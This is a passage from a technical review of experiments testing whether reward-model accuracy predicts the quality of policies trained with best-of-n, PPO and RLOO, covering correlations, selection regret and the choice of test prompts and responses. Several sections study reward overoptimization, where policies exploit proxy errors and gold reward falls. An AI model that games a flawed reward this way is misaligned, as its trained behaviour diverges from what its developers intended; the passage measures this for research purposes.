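| Pearson correlation | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The Kendall correlation is the easiest to interpret. If we pick two of the 90 comparisons at random, the one with higher accuracy also has lower regret about 83% of the time under best-of-n and 73% of the time under PPO, ignoring ties.

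Wen and colleagues call the relation between accuracy and regret weak despite a correlation of 0.75, because their plots show that regret varies considerably among proxies with similar accuracy. Based on the Pearson correlations, a straight line through the points accounts for 57% of the variation in regret under best-of-n and 41% under PPO. Under best-of-n, predicting regret from that line typically gives an error about two thirds as large as always guessing the average. Under PPO, the error is more than three quarters as large.

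The mean reciprocal rank is closest to a developer's problem, since it depends on whether the most accurate of nine proxies gives the best policy. Choosing a proxy at random would give 0.31 on average, so accuracy clearly helps. However, with one trial for each of the ten gold models, a value of 0.63 means that the most accurate proxy gave the best policy in only three to five trials. For PPO, a value of 0.52 means that it did so in one to four. The statistic doesn't measure how much gold reward a wrong choice loses, so some wrong choices may have lost very little.

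Wen and colleagues expected accuracy to predict regret better for best-of-n, which they describe as the more local and stable method, than for PPO. Another reason to expect this is that PPO depends on the distances between scores. Chance may also play a part, because each PPO policy comes from a separate training run, and two runs on the same reward model can end differently. In best-of-n, all ten reward models can score the same stored responses.

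The gap between best-of-n and PPO isn't consistent, though. When Wen and colleagues measured accuracy on responses from Llama 3 instead of the benchmark's own responses, the Spearman correlation was 0.64 for best-of-n and 0.65 for PPO. With responses from three other models, the correlation was again higher for best-of-n, by 0.08 to 0.18.

### Overoptimization depends on which model is gold

Wen and colleagues also followed the gold reward as best-of-n selection became stronger. They didn't need a new sample for each value of n. Once a prompt has $N$ stored responses, sorted from the lowest proxy score to the highest, the average result of best-of-n over every possible subset of $n$ responses is

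$$\sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\; r_{\text{gold}}(y_i).$$

The fraction is the probability that response $y_i$ has the highest proxy score in a random subset of $n$ responses. For the top response it equals $n/N$, so with 1,280 stored responses and $n = 640$, that response gets half the weight. The right-hand end of each curve is therefore noisy for a single prompt and is reliable only when averaged over many prompts.

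When the gold model was the one trained on clean labels, the gold reward hardly declined for any proxy, however large n became, but when it was the one trained with 15% of the labels swapped, the gold reward eventually declined noticeably for nearly every proxy. Some proxies for one gold model were about as accurate as some for the other, so you can't tell from accuracy whether overoptimization will occur.

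The two groups of proxies are also almost the same, since the two gold models share eight of their nine proxies. If a proxy's curve stays level under one gold model and falls under the other, whether it overoptimizes depends on where its errors are relative to the gold reward, not on the proxy alone.

Wen and colleagues relate the two patterns to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize it. They attribute the level curves mainly to random noise in the proxy and the falling ones to more complex errors. For the gold reward to fall, the proxies must give their highest scores to responses that the gold model scores low. This may happen because random swaps are never spread perfectly evenly. If by chance they affect an unusually large share of the examples of some rare kind of response, the model trained on them may learn to give such responses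 low scores. When that model serves as the gold reward, all the others will appear to overrate those responses.

The results that did not match the curve predicted for random noise come from a comparison across all the pairs. For each pair, Wen and colleagues normalised both models' scores and divided the average gold reward of the selected responses by their average proxy reward.

The predicted curve may be in the wrong place, because it applies to scores that haven't been normalised. At an accuracy of 75%, it predicts a ratio of 0.50, but if normalising gives both sets of scores the same spread, as it usually does, a proxy with purely random errors would have a ratio of 0.71. Normalising would move all points with the same accuracy by the same amount, though, so it can't explain why those points differ from one another. The falling gold rewards are stronger evidence, since normally distributed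 noise can't produce them.

Wen and colleagues calculate KL divergence with base-2 logarithms, which affects comparisons between their curves and those of Gao and colleagues. Base-2 logarithms put best-of-1,280 at a distance of $d = 3.05$ from the initial policy, while natural logarithms put it at 2.48. The curves of Wen and colleagues therefore seem to extend almost as far as the best-of-60,000 experiment of Gao and colleagues, at 3.16, although they involve much weaker selection.

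### Other sizes, data sets and KL penalties

Wen and colleagues used Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, for the additional experiment in which they varied either the size of the reward models or the amount of training data. They suggest that the correlation was low when they varied the amount of data because the models were too similar to each other. This is plausible, because a tenth of a data set of this size is still about 10,000 pairs. Gao and colleagues found that proxies were close to chance below about 2,000 pairs, which is far fewer.

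The size of a correlation depends on how much the proxies differ. If the accuracies in the main experiment were half as spread out, with the same slope and the same scatter around the line, the Pearson correlation between accuracy and regret for best-of-n would fall from 0.75 to about 0.50. With a quarter of the spread, it would be about 0.27. Including models with many swapped labels can therefore raise the correlation without making accuracy any more informative about two good models. Developers usually choose among reward models with similar scores near the top of a leaderboard, so a correlation from a wide range of models overstates how much accuracy will help them.

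Wen and colleagues also varied the KL penalty in PPO, from 0 to 0.1. Their main experiment had no penalty, following Gao and colleagues, but developers often use one. The condition with zero penalty should match the main PPO experiment, yet its Spearman correlation is 0.48 rather than 0.61. Neither figure has an error bar. If the 0.48 comes from new training runs, chance alone can change the correlation by 0.13, so a difference of that size between two penalties would be weak evidence that the penalty matters.

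### What 90 comparisons from ten models can establish

All 90 points come from the same ten reward models, so they are weaker evidence than 90 independent points would be. Each model appears in 18 of them, nine times as the gold reward and nine times as a proxy. If one model was trained on so many swapped labels that it disagrees with all the others, its points will have low accuracy and probably high regret, and those 18 points can create much of the correlation.

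The policies also link the points, because all nine regrets for one gold model depend on the gain from optimizing that model. If the PPO run against the gold model achieves 20% less gain than it should have, all nine NDRs come out 25% too high, whatever the quality of the proxies.

The usual formula for the uncertainty of a correlation assumes independent observations. The table below shows approximate 95% intervals for the two main results, calculated first as if all 90 comparisons were independent and then as if there were only ten observations.

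| Method | Spearman correlation | Interval with 90 independent observations | Interval with 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-1,280 | 0.75 | 0.65 to 0.83 | 0.24 to 0.94 |
| PPO | 0.61 | 0.46 to 0.73 | −0.03 to 0.90 |

The real uncertainty probably lies between these two cases. A positive relation is likely for both methods, but their intervals overlap even in the optimistic case. Because both methods use the same reward models, the comparison between them is somewhat more precise than the overlap suggests, but not precise enough to determine the size of the gap.

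Wen and colleagues report error margins for many of their other correlations, often around 0.04. They drew 64 different test sets and recalculated the correlation on each, keeping the same reward models and policies. The margins therefore show how much the result depends on the choice of test responses, but not on the choice of the ten reward models, which is the larger source of uncertainty. Recalculating the correlation ten times, leaving out one reward model each time, would give a better idea of that uncertainty without any new training.

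Swapping labels at random also produces reward models that are related in an unusually simple way. In the simplest case, each model's scores are the sum of a signal that all ten share and some independent normal noise. If $\rho_i$ is the correlation of model $i$ with the shared signal, the correlation between models $i$ and $j$ is $\rho_i\rho_j$. Two models with values of 0.95 and 0.80 would have a correlation of 0.76, an accuracy of 77% and a best-of-n regret of 0.24, whichever of them was the gold reward. The ten values of $\rho_i$ would determine all 90 accuracies and regrets, and accuracy would predict best-of-n regret perfectly.

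The observed correlation of 0.75 shows that even this family isn't quite so simple, and public reward models are likely to depart much further from the simple case. One may favour long responses and another cautious ones, so two models with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. The results for label swapping are therefore probably closer to the best case for accuracy than to the typical one.

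Swapped labels probably also make accuracy and reward variance rise and fall together, which would help accuracy predict regret under PPO. When one response is so clearly better that every labeller prefers it, training on clean labels keeps pushing the two scores apart until the penalty on large scores or the end of training stops it. With 15% of labels swapped, the better response wins only 85% of such comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry formula fits this best with a difference of 1.7 points. With 30% swapped, the best-fitting difference is 0.8. Noisier labels therefore reduce both accuracy and the spread of scores, which can vary separately in public reward models.

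All the models in this experiment date from 2024, and later work used other proxies and policies. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, found only a weak correlation between existing reward model benchmarks and the performance of optimized policies. *RewardBench 2* also found a difference between best-of-n and PPO. It recommends benchmark accuracy as a guide for best-of-n, but concludes that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for PPO, because the result also depends on the training setup. When Shang and colleagues trained policies on public reward models, accuracy on RewardBench 2 was a poor guide to which reward model would raise the gold reward most.

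## Experiments with one fixed gold reward and many proxy reward models

In the experiment with ten reward models, the gold reward changed from one comparison to the next. Other experiments keep one gold reward and change only the proxies. This is closer to the situation of a developer, who has one aim and several reward models to choose from. It also simplifies the measurement because, for a given initial policy, every proxy is compared with the same gold-trained policy. The proxy that raises the gold reward most therefore has the lowest policy regret, so researchers can rank proxies without training a policy on the gold reward.

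Accuracy predicted the gain in gold reward much less well in these experiments. Its rank correlation with that gain was between about −0.2 and 0.35, compared with 0.61 for PPO in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

### The accuracy paradox

In an early experiment, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024, *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*) trained three sizes of T5, an older Google language model, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. They ran separate experiments for relevance, factuality and completeness. For each task, they trained reward models for different numbers of steps, which gave proxies with accuracies of 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. They then optimized the policies against these proxies with PPO and scored them with a separate reward model for each task. In all three tasks and at all three sizes, a moderately accurate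 proxy produced the best policy.

Chen and colleagues conclude that moderately accurate reward models are better than highly accurate ones, and suggest that the highly accurate ones make the policy overfit. The evidence for this is weak. Their judges had accuracies of 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%, less than one percentage point above the best proxies. A judge that is wrong about three times in ten can easily score the worse of two policies higher. Accuracy was also measured against human labels, so a more accurate proxy didn't necessarily agree more with the judge.

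The results could also be due to chance, because the training settings list a single random seed. If a task had ten proxies and accuracy made no difference, the most accurate proxy would give the best policy only one time in ten. So when a moderately accurate proxy gives the best policy, that doesn't show that high accuracy does harm.

For relevance and completeness, the rewards from the most successful proxy varied more during training than those from the most accurate one, but for factuality they varied less.

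### Proxies trained on different mixes of responses

Razin and colleagues tested the role of variation directly, using ArmoRM as the gold reward. Their policy was Pythia-2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, which they first fine-tuned on example responses. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public data set that pairs each prompt with responses from other models. They used 33,135 prompts to train reward models and 8,284 to train policies.

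The five trained proxies differ in the share of training prompts whose responses the policy itself wrote, which was 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0%. The remaining prompts kept their UltraFeedback responses. ArmoRM labelled all the pairs. A sixth proxy is ArmoRM itself with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half of the policy's training prompts. This compressed model still ranks every pair correctly, but its scores on those prompts are almost equal.

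Razin and colleagues trained the policies with RLOO, which here generates two responses to each prompt and uses the score of each as the baseline for the other, so only differences between responses to the same prompt can affect training. They also rescaled each reward model so that its scores had a variance of one over all prompts and responses. Reward variance is then the share of the total variance that lies between responses to the same prompt. For ArmoRM it is only 0.26, so about three quarters of the variance in its scores is between prompts, where RLOO can't use it. The trained proxies have higher reward variance, probably because Bradley-Terry training only rewards a model for separating responses to the same prompt.

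| Proxy | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Place by gold gain after one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's responses | 0.63 | 66.0% | 3 |
| 75% | 0.62 | 65.6% | 2 |
| 50% | 0.56 | 64.0% | 1 |
| 25% | 0.44 | 61.6% | 4 |
| 0% | 0.31 | 58.7% | 6 |
| Compressed ArmoRM | 0.11 | 100% | 5 |

Razin and colleagues plot the gains without listing them, so the last column gives the only order of the six proxies that fits the rank correlations they report. An epoch here covers half of the prompts. The correlations with the gold gain after one epoch were as follows.

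| Property of the proxy | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own responses | −0.28 | 0.20 |
| Average of reward variance and accuracy | 0.94 | 0.83 |

The accuracy in the last row is an average over the policy's own responses and those in UltraFeedback. The combined measure does best, as the theory suggests, but with only six proxies, the difference between 0.83 and 0.94 could easily be due to chance.

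Variance predicts the gold gain better than accuracy only because of the compressed model, the one proxy that combines perfect accuracy with very low variance. Among the five trained proxies, reward variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses give the same order, so both have a Spearman correlation of 0.6 with the gold gain. The experiment confirms the theoretical result that a policy can learn slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model, but it can't show whether variance or accuracy is the better predictor among reward models trained in the ordinary way.

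The Spearman correlation with reward variance was also weaker in repetitions with a smaller policy, Pythia-1B, at 0.43, although the correlation with the combined measure stayed at 0.83. When Razin and colleagues fine-tuned the initial policy on UltraFeedback, the two correlations fell to 0.09 and 0.37. They explain that the policy's responses then resembled those in UltraFeedback, so all five mixes produced similar proxies, with reward variances between 0.69 and 0.76.

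### When a proxy beats the gold reward

Razin and colleagues also trained the policy on ArmoRM's scores. At first, this raised the gold reward more slowly than training on a proxy did. The proxy's advantage lasted for a couple of epochs, or roughly one pass over the prompts. It was larger with the Pythia-1B policy fine-tuned on UltraFeedback, where ArmoRM's reward variance was 0.32 and every trained proxy's was more than twice as high.

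The order reversed in longer training. When the policy was trained on a proxy, the gold reward levelled off sooner, and in some runs it fell as the policy exploited the proxy's errors. The full runs lasted only six epochs, or three passes.

The comparison between proxies also depends on whether training steps or KL divergence from the initial policy is held constant. Policies trained on accurate reward models usually needed less KL divergence to reach a given gold reward. One proxy can therefore yield a higher gold reward than another after the same number of training steps but a lower one at the same KL divergence. In such a case, the NDR and the formal definition of policy regret rank the two proxies differently.

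### The best public reward model differs by policy

In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained six initial policies with each of four public reward models for one pass over the prompts. ArmoRM was again the gold reward. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, the reward model with the best RewardBench score, produced the largest increase in gold reward for four of the six policies, although for one of those policies its lead was well within the variation between runs.

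For the other two policies, choosing it would have been a mistake. With a version of Llama-3.2-1B fine-tuned on UltraFeedback, it raised the gold reward by 0.278, while RM-Tulu-V2-8B raised it by 0.320 despite scoring 16 points lower on RewardBench. The selection regret is 13% for this policy and 16% for Pythia-1B. The initial policy also makes a large difference, since RM-Tulu-V2-8B was the best of the four for the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and the worst for Meta's own instruction-tuned version of the same model.

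High reward variance didn't identify the best public reward model. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance with all six policies, and training raised its own scores the most, but it gave the smallest gold gain for four of them. With Pythia-2.8B, its own score rose by 0.58 and the gold reward by only 0.09. Across the four reward models, the rank correlation between reward variance and gold gain was negative for four policies and zero for two. There were only four reward models per policy, but the results suggest that variance is useful mainly when the reward models have similar accuracy or when variance is extremely low.

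### Thirteen public reward models and four policies

Shang and colleagues published the largest of these experiments in April 2026. They used RLOO to train four language models on each of 13 public reward models, three times per combination, for 156 runs in total. ArmoRM was the gold reward. Each run made two passes over about 9,800 UltraFeedback prompts, with four responses per prompt. They measured the gold gain on 500 of these prompts and each reward model's accuracy on the UltraFeedback response pairs for the same prompts, using ArmoRM to label the pairs.

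They compared ordinary accuracy with a version they call harm-aware accuracy, which is based on their theory that an error usually does no harm if the misjudged response scores below the policy's average. For a pair of responses, harm-aware accuracy counts the proxy's ranking as correct if

$$r(x, y_{\text{rejected}}) < \max\{\, r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}),\ \bar r(x) \,\},$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average proxy score of ten responses that the initial policy gives to the prompt. With several rejected responses, the highest-scoring one must meet the condition. Here is an example with invented scores.

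| Prompt | Policy's average score | Chosen response | Rejected response | Ordinary accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | Right | Right |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.7 | Wrong | Right |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | Wrong | Wrong |

Ordinary accuracy is one in three and harm-aware accuracy is two in three. The proxy gives the same scores on prompts 2 and 3, but on prompt 2 the policy's average response already scores higher than both responses, so training will make both less likely, whichever one the proxy prefers. On prompt 3, the rejected response scores well above the policy's average, so training will make responses like it more common.

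The table below gives the results for each policy. The correlations are Spearman correlations with the gold gain, calculated from the gains and accuracies that Shang and colleagues list. For comparison, the last column gives the selection regret of the reward model ranked seventh of the 13 by gold gain.

| Policy | Correlation, accuracy | Correlation, harm-aware | Selection regret, accuracy | Selection regret, harm-aware | Regret of the middle reward model |
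|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | 25.7% | 0% | 25.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | 0.39 | 17.7% | 0% | 14.9% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.19 | 16.0% | 22.4% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3.1% | 3.1% | 2.5% |

No correlation reaches 0.4, and both are negative for OLMo. Choosing the most accurate reward model was about as good as choosing the middle one. Ordinary accuracy doesn't depend on the policy, so it always selects Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, which ranked sixth, tenth, seventh and ninth by gold gain.

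Harm-aware accuracy looks much better for the two Llama policies, where it selects the best reward model, GRM-Llama3.2-3B, but this result depends on a small difference. GRM was already second by ordinary accuracy, with 425 of 500 pairs correct against 432 for OffsetBias. If another sample of prompts had put GRM first, ordinary accuracy would have had a selection regret of zero for three policies and 22.4% for OLMo, slightly better than harm-aware accuracy. The improvement in the correlation for Llama-3.2-1B, from −0.11 to 0.39, is stronger evidence for harm-aware accuracy because it involves all 13 reward models.

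For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the two measures never differ by more than 0.4 percentage points. This policy had only general pretraining and started with poor responses, so its average score was nearly always too low for a mistake to count as harmless. Conversely, if a very strong policy's average were above the score of every rejected response in the test set, every reward model would have a harm-aware accuracy of 100%. The test responses therefore need to be roughly as good as the policy's own.

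Shang and colleagues also tried weighting each pair of responses by how likely the policy is to generate them, since errors on very rare responses should have little effect. This didn't help consistently.

The most serious failure came from internlm2-1_8b-reward, which ranked sixth of the 13 reward models in accuracy, at 82.8%. It gave the largest gold gain with OLMo but the smallest with each of the other three policies. With Llama-3.2-1B, it lowered the gold reward by 1.95, while every other reward model raised it by between 0.35 and 0.46. The three runs agreed closely, so chance variation in training doesn't explain the drop. Choosing this reward model would have meant a selection regret of more than 500%. A rank correlation counts a drop this large only as last place, so it understates how much gold reward a developer could lose.

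### Why accuracy predicted less than with swapped labels

These experiments differ from the one by Wen and colleagues in several ways at once.

| | Wen and colleagues | Razin and colleagues | Shang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxies | Ten models with different shares of swapped labels | Five training mixes and a compressed gold model | 13 public models |
| Policy | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | Pythia, 2.8 billion | Four models, 1 to 3 billion |
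| Method | PPO | RLOO | RLOO |
| KL penalty | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.0000001 | 0.0000001 |
| Spearman correlation of accuracy with NDR or gold gain | 0.61 | 0.20 | −0.21 to 0.34 |

The KL penalty is unlikely to be the reason. When Wen and colleagues repeated PPO training on the same ten reward models with penalties of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10, the Spearman correlations were 0.50, 0.67 and 0.63. The choice between best-of-n and policy gradient doesn't explain it either, because it changed the correlation only from 0.75 to 0.61 when the proxies and policy were the same. Nobody has compared PPO with RLOO on the same proxies, but Shang and colleagues found similar results with GRPO, which is closely related to RLOO.

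The correlation clearly depends on the policy. Shang and colleagues used the same reward models, prompts and training settings for all four policies, and ordinary accuracy was the same each time, but the correlation ranged from −0.21 to 0.34. The gains usually varied little between repeated runs, so most of this range must come from the policies. Wen and colleagues used only one policy in their main experiment, and accuracy may happen to work well for that policy.

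The correlations also depend on which reward models happened to be selected. With 13 reward models, a correlation of 0.34 has an approximate 95% interval of −0.26 to 0.75, and a correlation of 0.14 has one of −0.45 to 0.64. The results for Qwen and the larger Llama are therefore compatible with the 0.61 that Wen and colleagues found. The intervals for OLMo and the smaller Llama end below that, at 0.39 and 0.47.

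The narrow range of accuracies must also have lowered the correlations. The 13 public models agreed with ArmoRM on between 77.8% and 86.4% of pairs, and each of these accuracies has a standard error of about 1.7 points from the choice of 500 prompts. A narrow range alone doesn't make a correlation negative, but it makes a negative correlation more likely to arise by chance.

Training length probably contributed, but none of the experiments isolates its effect. Accuracy should matter more in long runs. Wen and colleagues used no KL penalty and a learning rate ten times as high, so their policies probably moved further from where they started. Razin and colleagues report correlations only after half a pass over the prompts, when the speed of learning matters most.

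The kind of proxy is the remaining difference and may be the most important. Public models, unlike label-swapped ones, differ in much more than noise. Six of the 13 public models belong to one family, Skywork-Reward-V2. Their accuracies ranged from 79.6% to 84.4%, but with Llama-3.2-1B their gold gains were all between 0.36 and 0.39. RM-Gemma-2B, from another developer, had the lowest accuracy of all 13 but gave a larger gain than any of the six. This suggests that a reward model's training data can matter more than a few points of accuracy. Separating this explanation from the others would require training the same policy, with the same settings, on both kinds of reward model.

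## Which test prompts and response pairs make accuracy predict regret

A reward model's accuracy depends on the test set, so measuring it on the wrong prompts or responses may be one reason it predicts regret poorly. The evidence favours testing on the prompts that the policy will train on or answer. It also favours using the policy's own responses, at least when the reward models learned from different kinds of text. Collecting more responses per prompt helps a little, and replacing accuracy with another statistic makes hardly any difference.

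### Matching the category of prompt

Wen and colleagues split the RewardBench prompts into five categories and calculated accuracy and regret separately in each. They correlated each category's accuracy with each category's regret across their ten reward models. In the table below, "same" is the Spearman correlation when accuracy and regret come from the same category, and "other" is the average correlation when accuracy comes from one of the other four.

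| Regret on | Best-of-n, same | Best-of-n, other | PPO, same | PPO, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday chat | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Harder chat | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Code | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Math | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Safety | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Under best-of-n, matching the category of the test prompts to that of the downstream prompts helps most clearly for math. Accuracy on math prompts correlates with math regret at 0.61, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy in the other categories. Excluding math, the average correlation is 0.65 when the categories match and 0.60 when they don't, so a general test works nearly as well for the other categories. For everyday chat, accuracy in any other category predicted regret better than accuracy on chat itself.

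*RewardBench 2* supports the same conclusion. It used 113 reward models to select among 16 responses and graded the selected responses on seven standard tests. Accuracy on the benchmark's math questions predicted results in math and coding especially well. Accuracy on its factuality questions correlated most strongly with the average result, probably because spotting false statements helps with many kinds of task.

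Under PPO, matching hardly helps. The average correlation is 0.41 with matching and 0.38 without, and math accuracy predicts regret on code (0.37) better than regret on math (0.15). Wen and colleagues suggest that prompt types influence each other during PPO. This is plausible because best-of-n selects a response to each prompt separately, whereas PPO changes one set of weights used for all prompts. A proxy's mistakes on safety prompts can therefore change how the policy answers math problems.

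Math regret may also be a noisy measurement. Under PPO, no category's accuracy had a correlation with it above 0.31. The NDR is unreliable when training on the gold reward yields little improvement, which may have happened with math.

### Rewording and replacing prompts

Wen and colleagues also tested what happens when the test prompts differ from the prompts used for optimization. They used GPT-4o either to reword a prompt without changing its meaning or to write a new prompt of the same category. They altered a growing share of the test prompts and measured accuracy on the altered set. Rewording had little effect on the correlation between accuracy and regret under best-of-n, but under PPO the Spearman correlation fell steadily as they reworded more prompts.

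It is surprising that rewording alone would lower the correlation. A possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that GPT-4o was instructed to turn any safety-related prompt into a new safe prompt. If it turned dangerous requests into harmless ones, the test could no longer measure whether a reward model prefers a refusal to a harmful answer. Under PPO, accuracy on safety prompts was the best predictor of regret in four of the five categories, so losing those prompts could lower the correlation even if wording doesn't matter.

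### Using a benchmark instead of the training prompts

Testing on a published benchmark changes much more than the wording of the prompts. Shang and colleagues measured the accuracy of 13 public reward models on RewardBench 2 and on the UltraFeedback prompts used for training. They relabelled the responses in both sets with ArmoRM, their gold reward, so both accuracies measure agreement with it. The table uses their reported gains and accuracies to compare how well each accuracy predicted the gold gain.

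| Policy | Correlation, training prompts | Correlation, RewardBench 2 | Selection regret, training prompts | Selection regret, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | −0.24 | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | −0.40 | 17.7% | 23.9% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.89 | 16.0% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.18 | 3.1% | 6.4% |

Accuracy on the benchmark was the worse predictor for every policy. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 always had the highest benchmark accuracy, but it ranked between tenth and last of the 13 reward models by gold gain. It also scored highest on the benchmark by harm-aware accuracy, which ignores most errors on responses that score below the policy's average. A developer who chose from these 13 using the official leaderboard, with its original labels, would have picked Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. Selection regret would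 then have been 36% for the larger Llama policy and between 3% and 24% for the others.

The reward models scored between 39% and 74% on RewardBench 2 and between 78% and 86% on the training prompts, so a narrow range of accuracies can't explain these results. The correlation for OLMo is still −0.83 without the two lowest scorers, so those two models don't explain the results either.

Shang and colleagues blame the decline on the difference in prompts. However, RewardBench 2 also has different responses and a harder format, in which the reward model must pick the one correct response among four, so their comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed. Still, the decline shows that a precise measurement on unsuitable test data can be worse than useless for choosing a reward model. There is also no theoretical guarantee that accuracy predicts regret when a test set omits prompts that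 matter in use.

### Who writes the test responses

Researchers disagree more about where the responses should come from. A policy in training produces its own responses, so testing reward models on those seems natural. Wen and colleagues built test sets with responses from one model at a time, including Llama 3, the model they optimized. They kept the prompts the same and drew 64 different sets of responses from each model.

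| Source of test responses | Correlation with regret, best-of-n | Correlation with regret, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Original RewardBench responses | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3 (the optimized model) | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Mistral | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Vicuna | 0.70 | 0.53 |

Llama 3's own responses gave the highest correlation for PPO but the lowest for best-of-n. The best-of-n result is odd, because best-of-n chooses among this kind of response. Changing the 64 test sets moves each correlation by about 0.04, so the advantage of Llama 3's responses over the original ones under PPO could be chance. Wen and colleagues conclude that sampling from the optimized model may not be necessary.

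Experiments by Razin and colleagues suggest the opposite. They tested each of their five trained proxies on the policy's own responses and on UltraFeedback responses.

| Share of training prompts with the policy's own responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | Place among the five by gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 3 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 2 |
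| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 1 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 4 |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 5 |

The proxy that scored best on UltraFeedback responses was the worst one to train on. Among these five proxies, the Spearman correlation with gold gain is 0.6 for accuracy on the policy's responses, −0.3 for accuracy on UltraFeedback responses, and 0.7 for the average of the two accuracies. Five proxies are too few to establish that combining the accuracies is better, but the best one to train on did fairly well on both. Razin and colleagues also report that proxies with high accuracy on other models' responses but low accuracy on the policy's own tended to cause overoptimization.

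They repeated the experiment in several forms. The correlations below also include the sixth proxy, the compressed version of ArmoRM. It ranks every pair correctly in both tests, so the difference between the columns comes from the other five proxies.

| Experiment | Correlation, policy's own responses | Correlation, UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.20 | −0.54 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.03 | −0.54 |
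| Pythia-1B, scores rescaled differently | 0.54 | −0.37 |
| Pythia-1B, another gold reward | 0.77 | −0.60 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.37 | −0.77 |

Accuracy on the policy's own responses was the better predictor of regret every time. The second and third experiments use the same reward models, so they aren't independent evidence.

### Why the results on response source differ

The most likely reason is that the two groups made their proxies differently. Wen and colleagues flipped labels at random, which spreads mistakes over all kinds of responses. A reward model trained on cleaner labels is then more accurate on responses from any source, so the choice of test responses matters little. For Razin and colleagues' proxies, more training on the policy's responses made them better at judging those responses and usually worse at judging UltraFeedback responses. Tests on the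 two kinds of responses therefore ranked the proxies in nearly opposite orders, so they could not both predict regret.

Fine-tuning Pythia on UltraFeedback made its responses more like the UltraFeedback ones, but accuracy on UltraFeedback responses then predicted gold gain even less well, at −0.77. This is evidence against another possible reason, that the policy differs more from the other models because Pythia writes much worse than most current models.

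*RewardBench 2* reports results from 17 reward models used in PPO. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy had different ancestors, or when the reward model had learned from different prompts than those used in PPO, even if the reward model scored high on the benchmark. Well-matched reward models with benchmark scores between 50 and 69 produced similarly good policies. In the main experiment of Wen and colleagues, the policy and all ten reward models started from the same Llama 3 model, which avoided a mismatch in ancestry. But shared ancestry alone can't explain the disagreement, because Razin and colleagues also built their proxies from the initial policy.

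Public reward models matter most to developers, and they fall between the two designs. Razin and colleagues list the accuracy of four public reward models on UltraFeedback responses and on the policy's own responses, for six policies. RM-Gemma-2B has the lowest accuracy on both kinds of response for every policy, so either test would rule it out. Choosing the model with the highest accuracy on UltraFeedback responses always gives RM-Tulu-V2-8B, which is the best choice for only one policy. Choosing by accuracy on the policy's own responses gives the best model for three policies, and for a fourth the best model ties for the highest accuracy. Average selection regret is about 10% with UltraFeedback responses and between 4% and 6% with the policy's own, depending on how the tie is broken.

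This supports testing on the policy's responses, but four reward models are too few to be conclusive. Always choosing GRM-Llama-3.2-3B would also have given an average regret of about 5%. A developer would also have to pay for new preference labels, since existing ones cover other models' responses.

### How good the two responses should be

Wen and colleagues found that the quality of the two responses mattered more than which model wrote them. They collected many responses to each prompt, sorted them by gold reward and divided them into bins. For each combination of bins, they built 64 test sets in which the better response came from one bin and the worse response from the other.

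Accuracy best predicted best-of-n regret when measured on pairs of a middling and a poor response, and PPO regret when measured on pairs of a top and a middling response. Wen and colleagues attribute this to PPO optimizing more strongly than best-of-n. PPO pushes the policy towards responses with a high gold reward, so the proxy has to score those correctly, while best-of-n depends more on how well the proxy scores middling responses.

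The explanation is reasonable for PPO, and it agrees with the theory that errors usually do no harm when the misjudged response scores below the policy's average. It is less convincing for best-of-n. With n = 1,280, a proxy that has 75% accuracy and purely random errors picks a response about 2.3 standard deviations above the average gold reward. That response is better than about 99% of the policy's responses, so mistakes among poor responses should hardly affect selection.

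Pairs of poor and middling responses may still reveal how noisy a reward model is. The table shows how often each of two proxies orders a pair correctly. One proxy's noise has half the spread of the gold reward, and the other's has the same spread as the gold reward.

| Difference in gold reward | Less noisy proxy | Noisier proxy | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 standard deviations | 56% | 53% | 3 points |
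| 1 standard deviation | 92% | 76% | 16 points |
| 3 standard deviations | nearly 100% | 98% | 2 points |

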